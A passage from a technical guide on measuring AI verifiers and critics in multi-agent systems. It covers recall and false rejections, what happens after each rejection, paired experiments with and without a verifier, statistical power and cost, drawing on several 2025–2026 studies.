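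Undecided reviews had a larger effect on one model in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. GLM-5.3-Flash accepted 90.5% of the wrong implementations and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. J would be about 8 points if it had decided every case, but the reported value is −2 because an undecided review counts as neither a rejection of wrong code nor an acceptance of correct code.

Evaluators should count refusals separately from garbled replies. A model that refuses the harder cases ends up with an easier test, so *JudgeSense* (2026) also compares judges on only the items they all answered.

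Unreadable replies are often caused by a fault in the test software. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts were unreadable, while another judge had almost none. Requiring a fixed output format made at least 99.8% of verdicts valid for every judge. Reading only the first token (the first small piece of text a model produces) is faster, but *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that this token was not a verdict in up to 49% of comparisons.

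A misread verdict is harder to notice than a missing one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used software that searched each reply for the word "CORRECT", so it read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The researchers noticed because the software counted no incorrect answers, although they had read wrong answers themselves. Panda's software fell back on keyword matching for 73 of MiniMax M2.5's 108 replies. MiniMax is one of the seven models recorded as rejecting everything, so a sample of those replies would be worth reading by hand.

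### What to report

The table below can serve as a template. It uses the running example, including the 60 unreadable replies and 20 severe errors assumed above. The intervals assume independent tasks, so clustered tasks need the correction from the previous section.

| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong; natural errors, labelled by an answer key |
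| Setup | Generator and verifier versions, prompts, tools, output format and test date |
| Base error rate | 20% in the test; 2% expected in use |
| Recall | 140 of 200, or 70% (95% interval 63–76%) |
| False-rejection rate | 40 of 800, or 5% (95% interval 3.7–6.7%) |
| Precision | 78% in the test; 22% at the expected error rate |
| Recall by severity | Severe: 6 of 20; other: 134 of 180 |
| Recall by error type | Rejected and total wrong answers for each type |
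| False-rejection rate by kind of work | Rejected and total correct answers for each kind |
| Threshold | None; otherwise its value and the cases used to choose it |
| Missing verdicts | 20 on wrong answers, 40 on correct ones; counted as acceptances, as in the live system |
| Missing verdicts counted as rejections | Recall 80%, false-rejection rate 10% |
| Missing verdicts left out | Recall 78%, false-rejection rate 5.3% |

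## Following each rejection to the final answer

A verifier can catch an error that the system then fails to fix. In the running example, only 70 of the 140 wrong answers that the verifier rejected became correct. To find out what happened to the other 70, the evaluator has to follow each rejection through to the final answer.

### Sorting the rejections

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the generator once on every task and save its first answers.
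2. Show these same answers to each verifier being compared, without the answer key.
3. After each rejection, give the generator its own answer and the verifier's criticism, and save the revised answer.
4. Grade both answers and sort the rejection by what changed.

Freezing the first answers ensures that every verifier checks the same errors. Otherwise, one verifier might look better only because the generator made mistakes that were easier to catch. The results still depend partly on chance, since the generator may revise the same answer differently on another run. Repeating each revision a few times shows how much this affects the results.

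So far the running example has included only repairs and damage. Suppose all 180 rejections turn out as follows.

| Outcome | First answer | Revised answer | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Wrong | Correct | 70 |
| Miscorrection | Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 40 |
| No change | Wrong | Same wrong answer | 30 |
| Damage | Correct | Wrong | 10 |
| No change | Correct | Same correct answer | 30 |

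Uptake is the share of rejections after which the generator changes its answer, here 120 of 180, or 67%. Uptake is more useful when calculated separately for justified and false rejections. The generator changed its answer after 110 of the 140 justified rejections (79%) and 10 of the 40 false ones (25%).

The table also shows what happened to the 200 original errors. The verifier missed 60 and rejected the other 140. Of those 140, the generator fixed 70, turned 40 into different errors, and left 30 unchanged. Better detection would help with the 60 missed errors, and presenting the criticism differently might help with the 30 unchanged ones. The 40 miscorrections need more specific criticism or a more capable generator.

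Some tasks need more categories. A coding task can have many correct solutions, so a revision may replace one with another. In a written report, an agent may delete a false claim without adding the true one. If the system allows several rounds of revision, the evaluator should grade the answer after each round, because the generator can repair an answer in one round and damage it in the next.

### Tanveer's three reviewers

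Tanveer used this procedure in the olympiad experiment. The generator was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 52 out of 100 without review. The reviewers included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b (from another model family), and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Every problem had a numerical answer, so a program could do all the grading.

| | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
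|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% (41 of 48) | 56% (27 of 48) | 4% (2 of 48) |
| False-rejection rate | 35% (18 of 52) | 2% (1 of 52) | 0% (0 of 52) |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answers unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score | 58 | 64 | 52 |

The reviewer with the highest recall led to nine repairs and three damaged answers, which is not a significant gain. A split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if review were equally likely to help or harm. With gpt-oss-20b, all 12 changes in correctness were improvements (p = 0.0005 under the same assumption). Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98 answers and changed no final answers, but it added to the cost.

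In one case of damage, the generator had correctly answered 17 to a problem about circles through sets of three points. The same-model reviewer cited a theorem about triangles to claim that some of the circles would coincide, and the generator changed its answer to 7.

### How a generator can hide a bad reviewer

The same-model reviewer rejected 18 correct answers but damaged only three, because the generator returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. Counting only the damaged answers therefore makes the reviewer look safer than it is. If the generator had changed all 18, the final score would have been 43, nine points lower than with no reviewer.

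Tanveer notes that all three correct answers the generator changed became wrong. This result can't be used to judge the quality of the criticism, because each problem has only one correct number and any change to it makes the answer wrong. The evidence against the reviewer is the 18 false rejections.

A low damage count can therefore come from a good verifier, or from a bad one whose objections the generator ignores. The difference matters when someone replaces the generator with a more compliant model. In the running example, if the generator changed its answer after every rejection and corrected wrong answers at the same rate as before (70 of 110), repairs would rise from 70 to about 89, but damage would rise from 10 to 40. The gain would fall from 60 correct answers to 49.

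The generator kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections but after only 9 of the 41 justified ones, so what Tanveer calls "revision inertia" can't be the whole explanation. After a false rejection, the generator may have worked through the problem again and reached the same correct answer. Whatever the reason, a damage count should always appear next to the false-rejection rate and the uptake of false rejections.

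### Limits of the pilot

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability affects which answers it rejects much more clearly than it affects how well the generator repairs them. The evidence for the effect on rejections is strong, with 17 correct answers that only the same-model reviewer rejected and none that only gpt-oss-20b rejected.

The evidence on repairs is harder to interpret. The paper describes miscorrection after an attempted change as almost identical for the two reviewers, at 39% and 43%, but these are shares of all rejections, not of attempted changes. When the generator changed a wrong answer, the new answer was also wrong in 23 of 32 cases (72%) with the same-model reviewer and 12 of 24 (50%) with gpt-oss-20b. The samples are too small to show whether this difference is real. The reviewers also rejected different sets of wrong answers, and the same-model reviewer's larger set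 may have included more problems that the generator could not solve. A fairer comparison would use only answers that both reviewers rejected.

The experiment also can't show that capability was the cause, because the reviewers came from different families and there was only one at each level. Tanveer gives no unaided score for gpt-oss-20b, so its success might come from greater skill at mathematics, different blind spots, or clearer criticism.

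At first, a tokens-per-minute limit cut off 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and the software counted the cut-off reviews as acceptances. Tanveer then shortened the input for all three reviewers by removing the answer-format instructions and showing only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The reviewers therefore often judged a solution without seeing its beginning, which may have caused some of the false rejections.

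Even after this change, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unusable and counted as acceptances. Tanveer points out that its true recall may therefore be higher than 56%. Its true false-rejection rate may also be higher than measured. If 8 of the 16 unusable reviews concerned correct answers, and all 8 would have been rejections, the rate would be 17%, still half that of the same-model reviewer.

The shorter input also changed how the weak reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved. It had mostly returned empty text, but now wrote fluent reviews that accepted nearly everything. Tanveer presents the study as a pilot of one configuration, with one generator, one difficulty band and one revision per rejection, so it doesn't show that small models are always useless as reviewers.

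### When most revisions are wrong

*Detection Without Correction* covers more models than Tanveer's pilot but has no separate verifier. Nilayam and colleagues studied debate, in which three copies of a model see each other's answers over five rounds, and self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer. They sort the responses into four regimes:

- A correct answer passes through unchanged.
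- A wrong answer passes through unchanged.
- The model replaces a wrong answer with a correct one.
- The model replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one.

The 14 cohorts in the main analysis combine five models, four benchmarks and the two methods. The share of wrong revisions ranged from 53%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash debating graduate-level science questions, to 94%, for the very small Llama 3.2 1B debating school mathematics. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The frequency of answer changes varied much more, from about 1% to over 20%.

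Because the paper counts every changed answer as a detection, chance variation can look like failed correction. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in five and otherwise gives one of many wrong answers. If its first answer is wrong and it simply tries again, it will usually give a different answer, which will be wrong about four times in five. The paper's method would record these changes as detections with a miscorrection rate of about 80%, even though the model had not noticed any error.

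The researchers used the least random setting, but this does not fully solve the problem, because asking a model to review an answer changes the prompt, and any change of prompt can alter the result. A better control would have the model answer each question again without seeing criticism or other agents' answers. The evaluator could then see whether review produces more changes, and better ones, than a second attempt does. Differences in formatting matter less. The method counts replacing 12π with 37.7 as a change, but stricter and looser matching rules still gave miscorrection rates between 51% and 92%.

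A more serious problem is that the fourth regime also includes correct answers that became wrong. The paper says such cases make up less than 2% of changes, but its own results contradict this. When GPT-4.1 revised its own answers to the science questions, it changed 126 of them; 83 ended up wrong and 43 correct. The 43 repairs should have raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 2. Replacing one wrong answer with another cannot lower accuracy, so about 55 of the 126 changes must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Unreadable answers could account for some of the fall, but not enough to bring the share of such changes near 2%.

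This is why miscorrection and damage need to be counted separately. A system can be useful even if a large share of its revisions are wrong, provided most of the original answers were already wrong. When GPT-4.1 agents debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 37% to 45%. The researchers attribute the gain partly to majority voting among the three agents.

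### Ignoring correct criticism

Uptake can differ greatly between systems that use the same model. *Precise but Uncoupled* measures uptake as the share of justified objections after which the team's next answer is different. The table compares the paper's two arrangements, the separate reviewer and the shared discussion.

| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86% | 64% |
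| Recall | 75% | 87% |
| Uptake of justified objections | 34% | 94% |
| Justified objections that led to a repair | 5% | 29% |
| Correct answers that survived a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The team with a separate reviewer ignored about two-thirds of the justified objections, but it also protected correct answers from mistaken objections. Review raised the share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points in that team and 6.7 points in the shared discussion, so the two differed much less in overall benefit than in how often they acted on objections.

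The shared discussion also seems to have started with better answers. The published rates imply that about 41% of its answers were wrong before review, compared with about 64% in the first team. Both figures include retries, so problems that needed several attempts count more than once. The researchers did not hold the first answers fixed, so they compared two complete systems, which also differed in who could see the answer, who had to approve it and how much text the agents generated. Low uptake may explain part of the accuracy gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

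They also tried changing how the criticism reached the generator. Requiring the generator to acknowledge the criticism lowered uptake from 34% to 17.5% and final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. The generator could acknowledge the criticism without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the material the generator was working from raised accuracy to 86.3%, although uptake was only 23%.

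A smaller replication with Gemma 3 27B reversed the accuracy ranking. The team with a separate reviewer acted on 9% of justified objections, compared with 74% in the shared discussion, but its accuracy was higher, at 65.6% compared with 58.7%. Uptake is therefore a poor target to maximise, though it is useful for finding where a system loses the benefit of good criticism.

### Checks between stages

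In a chain of agents, there may be no agent left to act on a late objection. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested a chain that produces financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer drafts the report, and a reviewer checks it for consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's figures across 140 questions, for example by shifting a dollar amount by 15–40%.

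With no added checks, 60.7% of the errors survived in the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4%, while checks after each of the first three stages left 16.2%. The check after the researcher caught 75% of the errors, and all three together caught 77%.

In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the checks between stages sent corrections to the next agent, whereas the check at the end could only detect errors. This weakens their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Nothing could change the report after the final check, so the 2.3-point difference between using only that check and using none must be random variation. A fairer comparison would let the writer revise the report after the final check.

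Some separate evidence suggests that early checks have an advantage. A GPT-4o judge without the source documents detected 72% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but 51% in the final report. Part of that drop may be because later agents left out the incorrect figures. The checks between stages also had access to reference values, which a working system often lacks, so their results are probably close to a best case.

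In 87 of the 266 cases where the verifier caught a wrong figure (33%), the figure disappeared but the next agent failed to use the correction. An evaluator who counts only surviving errors would score these cases as complete successes. They should be recorded separately, because a missing figure may be harmless in a summary but make a financial report unusable.

### What production teams record

Few production systems have known correct answers to check against, so teams often record whether people act on the verifier's comments. AI code review is the best-documented case. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes a review system at ByteDance with over 12,000 weekly users. Its developers track an "Outdated Rate" to assess whether programmers accept its comments. Code-review platforms generally label a comment outdated when the code it refers to has changed.

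Acceptance rates depend heavily on how a study defines acceptance. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on open-source Python projects and classed 71% as useful because a person had marked the discussion as resolved or said that they had dealt with the issue. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether suggested code entered the project. Across 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The 71% and 16.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the studies covered different projects and only the first included comments that did not suggest code.

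Both figures measure uptake, not whether the comments were correct. A programmer can close a discussion without fixing anything, apply a bad suggestion, or ignore a good one because the problem is minor. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that the most common reasons comments were left unresolved were incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply, so the reason for most of them is unknown.

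Presentation affects acceptance too. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools and found that short comments and those containing code were more likely to lead to changes. A team could therefore raise its acceptance rate by rewording comments without finding more real errors. Adoption also doesn't guarantee better code. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions, though some of those increases may have been necessary.

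Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example of how code can change without the fault being fixed. A reviewer notices that a function accepts negative quantities when it should accept only positive ones. In the first new version, a programmer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated but leaves the fault. The second version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The third fixes both problems by moving the check to another function, and the fourth edits that function and lets zero through again. Only the third version is correct, but a system that relies on changed lines would treat the problem as solved from the first.

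Alenezi simulated many such histories with small Python programs. The changed-line method classified the fault as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. This figure depends on how Alenezi constructed the histories, so it is not an estimate of the error rate on real projects.

To find out how often accepting a comment leads to a repair, a production team can take a random sample of comments, including those that programmers ignored. For each comment, the team checks whether the objection was correct and tests the code before and after the programmer's response. It can then sort the sample into the same categories as the 180 rejections in the running example. Repeating the tests on a later version of the code would also show which repairs lasted.

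## Comparing the system with and without the verifier

Tracking what happens after each rejection works when the verifier judges a finished answer. But some verifiers interrupt the generator partway through a task, so there is no complete first answer to grade. In these cases, the evaluator can run the whole system on the same tasks with and without the verifier and compare the final results. This also captures side effects that a list of rejections leaves out, such as an agent using up its allowed steps responding to objections.

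The two systems should have the same models, prompts, tools, step limits and grader. This table shows the tasks in the running example, sorted by their outcomes with and without the verifier.

| | With verifier: wrong | With verifier: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without verifier: wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Without verifier: correct | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The 70 tasks that only the system with the verifier solved are recoveries, and the 10 that only the system without it solved are losses. These counts match the earlier counts of repairs and damage because both systems start from the same saved first answers. On each of the other 920 tasks, both systems succeeded or both failed, so those tasks do not affect the gain of 60.

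### Net gain and the break-even error rate

Let *p* be the base error rate, *r* the share of failures that the verifier recovers, and *d* the share of successes that it loses. (In the earlier formula for precision, *r* stood for recall.) Recoveries then make up *p*·*r* of all tasks and losses make up (1 − *p*)·*d*, so

net gain = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

In the running example, *p* is 0.2, *r* is 70/200 = 0.35 and *d* is 10/800 = 0.0125. The gain is 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

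Both *r* and *d* depend on the generator as well as the verifier. The recovery share *r* is recall (70%) times the fraction of rejected wrong answers that the generator corrects (50%). Similarly, *d* is the false-rejection rate (5%) times the fraction of rejected correct answers that the generator makes wrong (25%).

Setting the net gain to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even error rate:

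break-even *p* = *d* / (*r* + *d*) = 0.0125 / 0.3625 = 3.4%.

Below this rate, the verifier reduces the number of correct answers. If the generator is wrong on 2% of tasks, then in every 1,000 tasks the verifier recovers 7 of the 20 failures but loses about 12 of the 980 successes, a net loss of about five correct answers.

This assumes that *r* and *d* stay the same, but a better generator's remaining errors may be harder to catch and repair. If *r* fell by half, the break-even rate would rise to 6.7%. A better generator might also keep more of its correct answers when the verifier objects, which would lower *d* and the break-even rate. An evaluator should therefore measure *r* and *d* again after changing the generator.

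The formula can also be used to choose which tasks to check. Suppose the 1,000 tasks consist of 500 easy ones with 5 errors and 500 hard ones with 195 errors. At the same *r* and *d*, the verifier adds about 64 correct answers on the hard tasks and loses about 4 on the easy ones. Checking only the hard tasks would therefore give about 4 more correct answers than checking everything.

### An accurate critic that lowered scores

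*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to study a critic that predicted failures well but often made agents perform worse. The critic was a small language model trained to read an agent's run so far and estimate the probability that the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 held-out samples, although these came from only 21 tasks.

When the estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. "Append" left the action in place and added a warning that the critic predicted failure. The researchers tried each method with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, which made four versions. They allowed at most three interventions per task.

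The experiments tested three agents on HotPotQA (100 questions that require facts from several documents), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (202 tasks in a simulated household). The table shows success rates averaged over repeated runs and the changes calculated from those averages.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Change with critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
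| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 points |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

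Even with the best version for each agent, the change in score ranged from −30.0 to +2.8 points. No version raised any agent's score on HotPotQA or GAIA. The small gains all came on ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time, so they had few successes to lose.

Most of the harm came from interrupting agents that were about to succeed. Vasudev and colleagues traced every loss they examined to an intervention in the first two steps. One HotPotQA question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without the critic, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After the critic intervened three times, the agent answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, and the grader marked it wrong. In other cases the agent kept searching until it ran out of steps. MiniMax-M2.1 left 3.3% of HotPotQA questions unanswered without the critic and 46.1% with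 it.

The researchers also replaced the critic with random interventions at the same rate. Qwen-3-8B then scored 49% on HotPotQA, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% with no interventions. This suggests that the critic's choice of when to intervene added little, but the comparison is imprecise because the same critic settings scored 54.7% in the main experiment.

The best gain, 2.8 points on ALFWorld, is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.014 in a one-sided test, which counts only improvements as evidence. If that p-value has not already been adjusted for testing four versions, it narrowly misses the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

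### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating *p*, *r* and *d* in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before adding a critic. Their own pilot, with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, found a failure rate (*p*) of about 89%, a recovery rate (*r*) of 12% and a loss rate (*d*) of 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore about 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so they predicted a gain. Rollback did improve results in the full experiment, but by only 2.1 points, compared with 4.7 in the pilot.

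The pilot's loss rate is based on very few successes. The published rates are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each), with 9 losses and 16 recoveries. If the critic made no difference overall, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 16 would occur about 23% of the time, so this pilot alone could not show that the critic helped.

A pilot of this size is much better at detecting serious harm. At the rates for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, 50 tasks would give about 15 losses and 2 recoveries, and the corresponding probability is 0.2%.

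The two-by-two table can also be used to check published figures, because recoveries minus losses must equal the change in score. The paper reports 61 recoveries and 62 losses for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would leave its score almost unchanged. But its score fell by at least 25 points on each benchmark, so those counts cannot describe the same runs and are not a sound basis for calculating a break-even rate.

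### Removing the verifier from TeamBench

*TeamBench* (Kim et al.) uses file permissions to keep the agents in their roles. The planner reads the full requirements but cannot change the code. The executor edits and runs the code but sees only a summary of the requirements. The verifier can read the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs, but cannot edit the code or run tests. The results therefore apply to a verifier that checks work only by reading it.

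The main ablation used 155 tasks, with Gemini-3 Flash in every role. Each task's score was the share of the grader's checks that the work passed. Removing the verifier raised the mean score by 5.5 points. (With partial scores there is no two-by-two table, so the evaluator averages the difference in score on each task.)

On one task, fixing a bug in the Django web framework, the team scored 0.33 without the verifier and 0.25 with it. The verifier requested an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke an existing test while adding it. On another task, building a program in several languages, the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the team then got full marks.

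The false-acceptance rates given earlier, 49% and 22%, come from a separate experiment that tested three models in the three roles in all 27 combinations. It covered 25 tasks and 2,025 runs, but only 1,083 runs ended with a verdict. The grader failed 778 of these, and the verifiers had accepted 384 of those 778, or 49.4%. If the 942 runs without a verdict are also counted as failures, the rate falls to 384 of 1,720, or 22.3%.

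The verifiers explicitly rejected only 394 of the 1,720 runs (23%) and gave no verdict on 55%, so the lower figure does not mean that they caught the rest.

Gemini-3 Flash was the weakest of the three verifiers. It accepted 77% of failing work and rejected 19% of correct work, which gives a Youden's J of only about 4 points. So, unsurprisingly, in the main ablation, removing this model's verifier did no harm. A better verifier might have raised the score.

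The effect did vary by model in a further comparison on 90 tasks, which counted only complete passes. Adding the verifier raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate from 33.3% to 37.8%, a difference of four tasks, and lowered Gemini-3 Flash's from 27.8% to 25.6%, a difference of two tasks.

The verifier seemed to help Claude Haiku 4.5 far more, raising its pass rate from 1.1% to 28.9%. But Haiku also passed more tasks as a single agent without the full requirements (31.1%) than with them (12.2%). Something other than the quality of its work may have affected these scores, so the apparent benefit needs checking before anyone credits it to the verifier.

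Kim and colleagues also found that the value of a team depended on task difficulty. They sorted the 155 tasks into five equal groups by how well a single agent with full access scored on them. The full team beat the single agent by 15.7 points in the hardest group and 8.8 points in the next hardest, but trailed it by 6.8 to 10.1 points in the other three. They attribute the losses on easy tasks to the verifier's interventions, but the full team adds both a planner and a verifier, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

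Part of the pattern would also appear if the single agent tried the tasks again. Some tasks are in the hardest group because the agent was unlucky and some are in the easiest group because it was lucky, so on a second attempt its score would tend to rise in the hardest group and fall in the easiest. Using one set of single-agent runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with the team would avoid this problem.

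### When two runs of the same system disagree

Agents often succeed on a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This happened even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

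A small early difference can determine a run's outcome. In one example, two runs by the same agent began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "Let me search" run went straight to a specific file and later inserted code in the wrong place, while the other searched more widely and fixed the bug.

Overall scores can hide how often an agent solves a task in one run and fails it in another, because lucky and unlucky results on individual tasks largely cancel out. One agent, Devstral-2, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% in all ten runs. But Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, in five attempts, it would solve 76% of tasks at least once and only 49% every time, which leaves 27% that it would sometimes solve and sometimes fail.

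Chance affects results most on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on each of 32 pairs of a task and a simulated user. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score hardly changed between runs.

In a paired experiment, these chance differences look like recoveries and losses. Suppose the generator in the running example always solves 750 of the 1,000 tasks, never solves 150, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. It still gets 200 wrong on average. If the evaluator runs it twice without a verifier, about 25 tasks will go from wrong to correct and about 25 from correct to wrong.

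The same thing happens if the system with the verifier produces new first answers instead of reusing the saved ones. If the verifier has the same effect on every kind of task, the evaluator will count about 86 recoveries and 26 losses instead of 70 and 10. The net gain is still 60 on average, but the break-even error rate appears to be 7.0% instead of 3.4%. An evaluator using these figures might reject the verifier for a generator with a 5% error rate, even though the verifier would help.

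Running the unverified system a second time shows how often outcomes differ between runs without a verifier. Subtracting these differences from the raw counts of recoveries and losses gives a rough correction. Here it leaves 61 recoveries and 1 loss. Both are somewhat too low, because the verifier also changes some of the outcomes that chance had affected, so the true counts lie between the raw and corrected ones. If the verifier acts only on finished answers, reusing the saved first answers avoids most of this chance variation.

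Vasudev and colleagues' results suggest that chance accounts for much of the apparent recovery in their experiment. With calibrated rollback, Qwen-3-8B recovered 7.7% of all HotPotQA questions. They also calculated that running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would raise its score by 11 points, so about 11% of questions changed from failure to success just because the agent tried again. A separate analysis in the same paper puts this figure at 5.3%. By either estimate, chance could explain most or all of the 7.7%. MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large for chance to explain.

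### How many tasks to run

The exact McNemar test shows whether the numbers of recoveries and losses in a paired experiment differ by more than chance would explain. Like Kwon's file-by-file comparison, it ignores the tasks where both systems did equally well and treats each of the others as a coin toss between a recovery and a loss.

At the running example's rates, 100 tasks would give about 7 recoveries and 1 loss. If recoveries and losses were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 0.07. With 200 tasks, the expected split is 14 to 2, and the probability falls to 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 0.004.

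| Tasks | Expected recoveries | Expected losses | p-value for that split | Chance of reaching p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 | About 44% |
| 200 | 14 | 2 | 0.004 | About 85% |

The last column matters for planning because actual counts will vary around the expected ones. An experiment with 100 tasks would detect this 6-point gain less than half the time.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 cases differ and an approximation otherwise. Many verifier experiments will have fewer than 25 such cases, as both examples in the table do.

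For planning, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at p < 0.05. Written in terms of the net gain *g* and the share of tasks *s* on which the two systems disagree, it is

tasks needed = 7.85 × (*s* − *g*²) / *g*².

For a gain of 0.06 and disagreement on 0.08 of tasks, the formula gives 167 tasks. The exact test needs slightly more because it is more conservative than the approximation behind the formula. If the system with the verifier produces new first answers, as in the earlier example, disagreement rises to 0.112 and the comparison needs about 236 tasks. Smaller gains take many more tasks to detect, about 1,560 for a gain of 0.02 with disagreement on 0.08 of tasks.

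For the same reason, a smaller effect can be stronger evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares changes to systems that answer questions about videos. A gain of 3.0 points from one kind of change was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first kind altered few answers and the second altered many.

Sample-size calculators often assume that the two systems worked on different tasks. For 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the standard formula for separate sets of questions typically gave a sample about twice as large as the formula for two systems answering the same questions. Correcting such a calculator's answer by hand can make the sample too small. An evaluator needs 1,028 questions to compare models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, but three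 common calculators give 515 if the user multiplies their answer by one minus the correlation.

### More runs or more tasks?

Running each system several times on every task reduces the effect of chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between runs on the same question from the variation caused by the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of models, the variation between runs was usually larger, so averaging repeated runs can make a comparison much more precise.

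On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the analysis doesn't pair their results by problem. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. For coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

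Their calculation covers only differences on those 500 tasks. Repeated runs cannot show whether the verifier would help on other tasks, and a small set may happen to contain the errors it is good at catching. If the evaluator can run each system 400 times, using 400 different tasks will usually give a more reliable overall estimate than running 100 tasks four times each. Repeated runs make more sense when suitable tasks are scarce or when the evaluator needs to know which tasks are borderline.

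Repeated runs of the same task are clustered, so the evaluator should average each system's results on each task before comparing the systems. The exact McNemar test doesn't apply to these averages, but the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks and recalculating the gain.

Related tasks are clustered too, and the correction can be large. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, allowing for this clustering raised the number of questions needed to separate two models from 432 to 13,621, because most of the difference came from a few subjects. A verifier that catches errors in only one kind of task would cause the same problem.

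## Weighing the gain against cost, severity and other uses of the budget

The verifier in the running example raises accuracy by 6 percentage points over no verifier. But it uses extra computation, and spending the same money another way might have produced a similar gain. The 6-point figure also gives every error equal weight, regardless of severity.

### Cost per extra correct answer

Suppose each check costs $0.05 and each revision costs $0.20. Checking 1,000 tasks then costs $50 and the 180 revisions cost $36, for a total of $86. The system produces 60 more correct answers, so each additional correct answer costs about $1.43.

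The cost per extra correct answer depends heavily on the generator's error rate. At 5%, the same verifier would cost about $66 per 1,000 tasks and add only about 6 correct answers, or roughly $12 each. As the error rate falls toward the break-even point of 3.4%, the cost per extra correct answer rises without limit. If the verifier adds no correct answers, as with the weakest of Tanveer's three reviewers, the figure is meaningless.

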